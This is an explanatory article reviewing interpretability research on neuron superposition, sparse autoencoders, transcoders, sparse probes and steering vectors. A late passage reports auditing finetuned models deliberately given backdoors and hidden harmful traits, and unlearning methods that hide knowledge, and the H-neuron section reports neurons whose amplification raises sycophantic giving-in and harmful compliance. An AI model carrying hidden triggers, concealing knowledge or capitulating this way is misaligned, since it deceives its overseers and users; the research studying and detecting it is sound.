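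The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also maintains that superposition occurs in neurons. Shone and Dunlap cite work by Nanda and colleagues from 2023 as evidence that models spread the recall of facts over many neurons. We would expect this under superposition, but also if each neuron contributed one readable part of the answer. In Shone and Dunlap's own experiments, the neurons involved in a fact generally represented concepts related to it, which favours the second explanation. Nobody in this debate needs to claim that every neuron has a single meaning, and Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

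### What would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers could test these explanations by tracking how a neuron changes during training. More lists of the texts that activate it won't settle the question, because every explanation allows for neurons that fire on apparently unrelated things. If Cammarata is right, researchers who save copies of a model during training should find that each new meaning grows out of an older one. Under superposition, two features can share a neuron just because they rarely occur together, so a new meaning could appear with no link to the old one.

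Researchers could also train the same model several times from different random starting weights. As Cammarata points out, superposition would let a network combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so the pairings should differ between runs. If the same strange pairing kept appearing, the two features would probably have something in common that people had missed.

Superposition also predicts that a later part of the model can use the combination of neurons. If a car feature is spread over several dog neurons, a later neuron should fire when those neurons are active in the car's pattern and stay off when they fire for dogs. Researchers could insert that pattern artificially and check whether the model behaves as if the input contained a car. Several well-tested circuits of this kind in a language model's MLP layers would be strong evidence against both Cammarata's and Linsefors's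 views.

Neurons' outputs provide another test of superposition. A neuron that helps represent several features in superposition adds the same output vector for all of them, so when one feature activates it, its output should also contribute to the others. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is hard to reconcile with heavy superposition, although a search for recognisable concepts could miss small contributions that only add up across many neurons.

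A more direct approach is to count the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes a measure of how many features a layer effectively represents, based on how a sparse autoencoder's activity is distributed over its units. A count higher than the number of neurons would mean superposition. The count's accuracy depends on the autoencoder, which might split one concept across many units or miss rare concepts.

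Repeating Cammarata's size experiment with language models may be the fairest test. Researchers would train models on the same text that differ only in the width of their MLP layers, then compare what their neurons respond to. If Cammarata is right, neurons in the narrower models should have broader meanings, such as one neuron for all rivers. They should instead have more unrelated meanings if superposition in neurons is the main cause.

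## Did sparse autoencoders find the readable units that neurons did not provide?

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, a layer's features still exist as directions across many neurons. Nobody can inspect every direction to find them, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for a set of directions that can describe each token's activations with only a few at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

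An SAE receives a vector x, such as the activations of all the neurons in an MLP layer at one token, and tries to reproduce it. In between, it has a row of units, usually many more than x has entries. First, the encoder calculates an activation for each unit i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the unit's input weight vector and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder then multiplies each unit's output vector, dᵢ, by the unit's activation and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b:

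x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

So far, this is the same design as an MLP layer of the older ReLU type. The difference lies in what training rewards. Over millions or billions of tokens, training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the units' activations, and λ sets the balance between them. In the simplest version, the output vectors all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the activations smaller and the vectors longer. No one specifies in advance which features the SAE should find. Researchers call the trained units learned features and the whole set a dictionary.

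For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart, as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to B and C, so neither is easy to read. An SAE with three units could use the three directions as both its input weights and its output vectors, with all constants set to zero. If only B is present, at strength 2, the neurons' activations are −1 and 1.732.

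| Unit | Direction | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.866) | 2 | 2 | (−1, 1.732) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.866) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction is perfect, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Activations of 1, 3 and 1 would also give a perfect reconstruction, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but the loss would be 0.5. The penalty therefore favours the description with only B present.

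The penalty also trains the SAE to understate every feature's activation slightly. If the SAE lowers B's activation from 2 to 1.95, the squared error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the total loss falls. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

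### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two steps as an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. The first term of its loss is therefore ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where x is the layer's input and TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The transcoder is in effect a wider and sparser substitute for the layer.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method for tracing circuits. An SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons. To find out how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, a researcher has to follow all those neurons through their nonlinearities, and the answer changes with the input. With transcoders, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is

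activation of the earlier feature × (d · e′)

where d is the earlier feature's output vector and e′ is the later feature's input vector. If d · e′ is 0.4 and the earlier feature has an activation of 5, it adds 2 to the later feature's weighted sum. The factor d · e′ is the same for every input. Ordinary ReLU neurons have this property too, so it is an advantage over SAEs more than over neurons.

A similar product of a feature's input vector and each token's embedding can suggest what activates the feature before anyone looks at text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which suggests the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

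Dunefsky and colleagues also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from a small model, Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in the top examples of 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. The counts were similar, but 16 of the 38 SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features.

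### A model with 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made an influential case for SAEs by applying them to a one-layer transformer with only 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer and mostly studied one with 4,096 learned features.

One of the researchers rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. For each one, he formed an interpretation and gave it up to 14 points, based on his confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit promoted. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median learned feature scored 12.

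Learned features also did better than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. Claude, Anthropic's language model, used a description of when a unit fires to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text.

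Someone reading individual neurons would almost certainly have missed this Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three weights largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

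This is good evidence that a layer can represent something readable that no single neuron in it shows. The median score of 0 is weaker evidence about neurons in general. A model with only 512 neurons for all the prose, code and foreign-language text in its training data is much more likely to use each neuron for several purposes than a model with hundreds of thousands. Also, one person on the team that built the SAEs did the rating and judged each neuron against a single interpretation, so a neuron with two clear meanings would have scored badly.

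### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model that people actually used, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream partly to save computing, because it has fewer coordinates than an MLP layer has neurons.

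Many of the features were much more abstract than Arabic script. One fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other programming mistakes. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on correct code, the model reported an error that hadn't occurred. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. These effects are strong evidence that the feature represents programming errors, because the researchers hadn't used such effects to train the SAE or to interpret the feature.

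Another feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in other languages, and on images of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Holding the feature at ten times its highest normal activation made the model describe itself as the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also compared the features with neurons. For a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, they searched all earlier layers for the neuron with the most closely correlated activations. For 82% of the features, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower, so the best-matching neuron could explain at most 9% of the variance in the feature's activations. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

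The low correlations show that the SAE wasn't just rediscovering neurons, but the neurons could still have been readable. A residual-stream feature for San Francisco could combine the outputs of readable neurons for Californian cities, famous bridges and technology companies, none of which would correlate strongly with it. The descriptions are more direct evidence about whether the neurons were readable, but the paper gives few details of Claude's design. If its neurons were gated and the test treated each as one unit, it would have mixed positive and negative activations, which may occur on unrelated inputs.

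A readable feature may also not fire every time its concept appears. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a follow-up in which Claude searched 160,000 snippets of text for the concepts behind several of these features. The features didn't match the concepts perfectly, and there was some evidence that broad topics were shared among several features.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. To measure how much the SAE missed, they replaced the residual stream at that point with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

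The same SAE scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the harm done by the reconstruction with the harm done by setting the residual stream to zero. Even a poor reconstruction would score well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream ruins a language model. The comparison with a smaller computing budget gives a better idea of how much the reconstruction harms the model, but it covers the error from only one layer. Someone who wanted to describe the whole model through learned features would have to deal with errors from every layer.

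Not all of the features learned from GPT-4 were readable either. Gao and colleagues sampled the features' activations at random, instead of taking the strongest, and report that a large share were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They hoped that larger SAEs and better methods would solve this.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries can split a feature from a smaller dictionary into several more specific features, as well as adding new ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 features. The dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled them until they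 found that it fired on base64 strings that decode into ordinary text.

That discovery is the best argument that splitting can be useful, because nobody would have thought to look for such a distinction. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary summarizes a larger one. But one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word *the* in different contexts, and it's hard to see why that is the natural number. Someone interpreting a neuron has to decide whether the *Titanic* and other voyages are one meaning or two, while someone using an SAE makes much of that decision by choosing the dictionary size.

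Absorption causes more trouble for anyone who relies on a feature's description. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example based on earlier work by Chanin and colleagues. An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word *lion*. The specific feature can stop the general one from firing on *lion*.

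The sparsity penalty can favor this. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions, both with a strength of 1 when the word is *lion*. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second unit's direction instead lies halfway between the two, a single activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The first unit then doesn't fire on *lion*, but it still fires on *lamp* and *letter*, so its top examples would look like those of a perfect "starts with L" feature.

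Researchers have tried to prevent this by training SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without the specific features, so its general features have to respond to *lion* themselves. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in the SAEs they trained on MLP layers, but they note that the available test may not suit such SAEs.

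### Different features from the same model

If a model has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on it should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, first using the features' input vectors and then using their output vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and the cosine between the partners' vectors was at least 0.7 in each.

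SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features with each other. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Descriptions of the unshared features predicted activations less well on average than descriptions of the shared ones, but some predicted them very well. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE fired on fragments inside longer words. Each SAE therefore misses some readable features that another would have found.

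The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty on GPT-2 had reported over 90% agreement. A researcher could therefore get more consistent features by accepting a smaller dictionary or a worse reconstruction, but consistency doesn't prove that the model uses those features.

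This kind of training may be unable to solve part of the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them. For example, if every mention of a river in the training text also named its country, one unit for both would reconstruct the activations as well as two. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

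Neurons don't have this problem, because anyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons. But learned features may be more stable than neurons across separately trained models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer from different starting weights and matched each unit to the one it correlated with most in the other model. The median correlation was 0.72 for learned features and 0.46 for neurons.

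### Readable features in random models

Heap and colleagues asked whether SAEs would find readable features in a model that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random ones in several ways. They trained SAEs on both the trained and random versions, and had a language model describe 100 sampled features from each SAE. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activate the feature.

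In many cases, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. A random network given consistent vectors still preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE can find units for single words, which are easy to describe.

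The features of trained and random models did differ in other ways. In trained models, features in later layers tended to fire on a wider range of tokens, which would be expected if they represented something more abstract. In random models, features in every layer mostly fired on only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, where they could interpret the single-token features but hardly any others. In that experiment, the automated scores separated the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in scores in their smallest models, so the two results are compatible.

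The test undermines the use of a high average description score as evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. It doesn't show that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were artefacts. The programming-error feature changed the model's output in the way its description predicted, and a random network has nothing comparable because it can't write text.

### Cost and coverage

Even Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the SAE's 34 million units never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues later cut the share of dead units to 7% in their GPT-4 SAE by changing the starting weights and the training loss.

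Rare concepts are harder to capture. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept usually got its own feature only if it appeared more often than about once per N tokens, where N is the number of live features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion live features. In *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah compares such rare features to dark matter. The SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners, which suggests there are at least a hundred times as many features.

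A missing feature doesn't always mean missing information, because learned features can identify something in combination. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together pick out New York City. Neurons can also identify things in combination, so the lack of a neuron for each city is no reason to prefer an SAE.

SAEs also require a lot of computing. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion weights. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with existing methods would take much more computing than training the model did.

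In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had been among the main developers of SAEs, announced that it would put less work into them. The team had tried to use SAE features to detect harmful intent in users' messages, but simple probes trained on the model's activations worked better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of message. However, a probe needs labelled examples of something a researcher has already thought of. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, summarises the usual defence of SAEs in its title. The base64 features are a small example of such a discovery.

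SAEs produced large numbers of units with one recognisable meaning, including some that no single neuron would have revealed. The set of units isn't definitive, because it depends on the dictionary's size and even on its random starting weights. SAE features also describe an approximation of the model, while the neurons' activations determine an MLP layer's output exactly. If neurons were nearly as readable as SAE features, the case for training an SAE would be much weaker.

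## How many neurons does it take to detect or steer a concept?

With SAEs, researchers get the units first and then have to work out what each one means. A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as French text or harmful requests, can instead look for the neurons that track it. This takes labelled examples, but nobody has to describe a neuron first. It also shows whether one neuron is enough or several have to be combined.

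### Linear probes and sparse probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. If a₁, a₂, … are the activations of a layer's neurons, the probe calculates

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where p is the estimated probability that the text has the labelled property. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b to fit the labels, while the language model itself stays the same. For example, if only one neuron has a weight, of 2, and b is −3, an activation of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 and an activation of 0 gives 0.05.

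A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons and gives all the others zero weight. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 10,000 contains about 167 billion sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, first kept the neurons whose average activations differed most between text with the target property and text without it. For small k, they then used an optimisation method that can provably find the best set among those neurons. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated.

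They probed for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The properties included the language of a speech in the European Parliament, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, and facts about people such as their occupation. They scored each probe by its F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

### One neuron for French, three for "social security"

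Single neurons worked best for properties of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that were active almost only in French text, in code written in Go, or in documents from the US Patent Office. Many programming languages have the keyword *return*, but one neuron fired on it only in Go.

Setting a French neuron to zero made models worse at predicting French and hardly affected other languages. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, it rose by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has many other neurons that help with French, so a neuron can detect French very well and still contribute little to predicting it.

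Gurnee and colleagues thought these neurons were monosemantic but said this was extremely hard to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stopped firing inside comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that a random sample of text would never include it.

Compound words gave very different results. The model receives "social security" as two tokens, and the phrase means something that neither word means alone. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fired on the phrase but not on either word in other combinations. They found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens,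 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples were German words starting with "Schönhe", so its top examples alone would have suggested yet another meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues could identify "social security" almost perfectly by adding the activations of three neurons from the same layer, even though each neuron was ambiguous on its own. The invented activations below show how this can work.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
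|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| unrelated phrase 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| unrelated phrase 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each neuron fires more strongly on some unrelated phrase than on "social security", so no cut-off on a single neuron would isolate the phrase. A cut-off of 10 on the sum of their activations does, because "social security" is the only phrase they all respond to. This arrangement suits phrases because there are far more phrases than neurons, and only one two-word phrase can end at any given token.

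Gurnee and colleagues called this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, which would be expected if those neurons had to suppress interference, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the view that MLP neurons are free of superposition, at least in early layers. But the researchers added the three neurons together themselves and didn't check whether any later part of the model combines them.

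A probe can need several neurons even without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, so a probe for athletes would need several of them even if each had a single meaning. Researchers can check whether only one of these neurons fires for each athlete, as it should if each covers its own sport. A probe for "living female footballer" might need one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. The check doesn't help here, because all three neurons should fire together, just as they would in superposition.

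### Do larger models need fewer neurons?

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, but the trend varied widely by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with a few neurons as the models grew, while detection of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. The smallest models had the best single neurons for detecting some of the simplest properties of the text.

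Gurnee and colleagues suggest that model size has two opposing effects. A larger model can have a neuron for a property that a smaller one couldn't represent separately, but it can also replace a broad neuron with several narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, although each would be easier to describe. The number of neurons a probe needs therefore depends partly on how closely the researcher's label matches the distinctions the model makes.

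### What a successful probe leaves open

A label can also misdescribe a neuron that predicts it well. If a dataset contains politicians' names and random tokens, a neuron that fires for any person will look like a politician neuron. If the dataset contains only names, of politicians and other people, a neuron that fires for any political content will also look like one.

A high score may also depend on how common the property is in the test. Suppose that in a test, a neuron fires on 960 of 1,000 tokens from paper titles and 20 of 1,000 other tokens. Its F1 is 0.97. But if ordinary text has 100 other tokens for every title token, the neuron will fire about twice as often on other tokens as on title tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron, with an F1 above 0.95 for paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, so "titles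 and headings" would have been a good description.

Even with the right label, a probe shows only that the activations contain enough information to predict the property. The model may never use that information, or may use it for something else that tends to occur with the property. Probe training also ignores the model's output, so it doesn't favor neurons that affect what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues found better evidence of use by removing the French neuron, which changed the model's predictions.

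### SAE features and plain logistic regression

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

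The SAE probe for each task was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The main alternative was logistic regression on the residual stream. The other alternatives were four standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

To test whether SAE probes improve on the five standard methods, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task twice, once from the standard methods alone and once with SAE probes added. They chose each method by its score on one set of examples and reported its score on another, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best would have favoured SAEs unfairly. With SAE probes added, they chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

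Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes did no better on average than standard methods when there were few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. They did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. Overall, they beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of tasks. A version that used features from every token won 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the standard probes could also use every token.

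An SAE feature can be narrower than its description suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested them on French translations. An automated description of the best SAE feature read "mentions of living rooms". On English, the feature had an AUC of 0.99, meaning it ranked a random sentence with the phrase above a random one without it 99% of the time. On French, its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

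Features sometimes revealed problems with the data. One feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text mostly by firing on full stops, because more of the ChatGPT examples ended with one. Another fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. On the mislabelled sentences, that single feature was right more often than a logistic regression, perhaps because it had less freedom to learn the errors. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find both problems with ordinary logistic regression.

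They acknowledge that even a model's true features might improve probes only slightly. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether SAE features are real, but stronger evidence that a readable unit isn't automatically a better detector. The results also provide little evidence about neurons, because the standard probes used the residual stream. Other researchers have since compared sparse probes on neurons with those on transcoder features.

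### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote the examples, including 144 per concept for training. The detection tests included deliberately misleading passages that used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, they added a vector to the residual stream while the model responded to an instruction, trying 14 strengths per concept. A language model then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores a, b and c, which is 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c). It is zero if any of the three is zero, so a fluent response that includes the concept but scores zero for following the instruction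 gets zero overall.

| Method | Detection (AUC, guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average residual stream on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, for detection, or adding a written request to the instruction, for steering. Prompting steered best by far, followed by retraining the model on examples.

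The low detection score of 0.695 for SAE features seems to come mostly from their descriptions. Wu and colleagues took each concept from the automated description of an SAE feature and first tested that feature as the concept's detector. When they instead used the training examples to choose a feature, the score rose to 0.917, so the SAE usually had a suitable feature, but the descriptions often failed to identify it.

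High detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in each passage, without using Gemma's activations, scored 0.914. Much of what the probes detected was visible in the text itself, at least in these synthetic passages.

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but almost the worst steering vector. A simple example suggests why. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream equals the concept plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, in the direction (1, 0), so adding the probe's direction also lowers a coordinate that should stay the same. In this example, the difference in means is (1, 0). When tested, it steered better than the probe, though still far worse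 than prompting.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) is more favorable to SAEs than *AxBench*, and argues in its subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". It uses *AxBench*'s ratings with Gemma-2-9B and data from Stack Exchange forums.

### Neurons chosen without labels

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used to both detect and steer concepts without any training or labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a tool called the J-lens that interprets output vectors.

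These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a fairly good result for neurons, because labels are a big advantage, as the two SAE scores in *AxBench* show. It also supports the accuracy of the descriptions, since a neuron with a badly wrong description would make a poor detector.

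Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. This fits their earlier finding that a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts at once, since steering with a vector that added both would have side effects. But matching trained steering vectors may be a modest standard, because most of them fell far behind prompting in *AxBench*.

Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Every neuron in a finetuned model has a counterpart in the original, so Shone and Dunlap could compare the two models neuron by neuron. This would be harder with SAEs, because separately trained SAEs don't give matching lists of features. Shone and Dunlap tested models that had been deliberately trained to have problems. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after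 a trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used the weights to build methods for finding such behaviour. They also report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

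The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) shows that a strong enough push on a single neuron can change what a model claims to be. It tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream in one run, subtracting it in another, and asking "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron's vector was added.

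At full strength, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream at that layer, almost certainly far more than one neuron normally adds. The replies therefore show what each output vector can make the model write, but not what the neuron does in ordinary use. The experiment also used only one question, and no person checked the labels that a language model gave the replies. Measuring how much of the effect depends on neurons in particular would require adding random vectors of the same length.

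Steering and ablation can give very different estimates of how many neurons a concept involves. One neuron can be enough to steer a model because the researcher chooses how much to change its activation. Ablation removes only what the neuron was contributing, which in a large model is often very little.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a sparse probe on something less concrete than French or social security. They looked for neurons that predict hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They then measured each neuron's contribution at the tokens of the answer:

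contribution = (length of activation × output vector) / (length of the layer's total output)

They trained a logistic regression on these contributions and penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they called H-neurons, made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 0.02 per thousand, or about nine neurons.

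The table shows how often probes on H-neurons, or on the same number of random neurons, correctly classified new answers as true or hallucinated. The last two columns are for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | H-neurons per 1,000 | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
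| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

Gao and colleagues trained their H-neuron probes only on trivia, but the probes also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, the H-neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random neurons and worse than guessing, although Gao and colleagues describe the advantage over random neurons as consistent. A handful of random neurons predicted hallucination on trivia somewhat better than guessing in every model, so weak prediction isn't evidence that neurons have a special role.

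To test whether the H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, believe misleading text, give up a correct answer when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The increase averaged roughly 3 percentage points per unit of the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. It wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the rate of giving in to challenges rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, which produces hallucinations when a model doesn't know the answer. The probes also worked on versions of the models from before instruction training, so the neurons probably form early.

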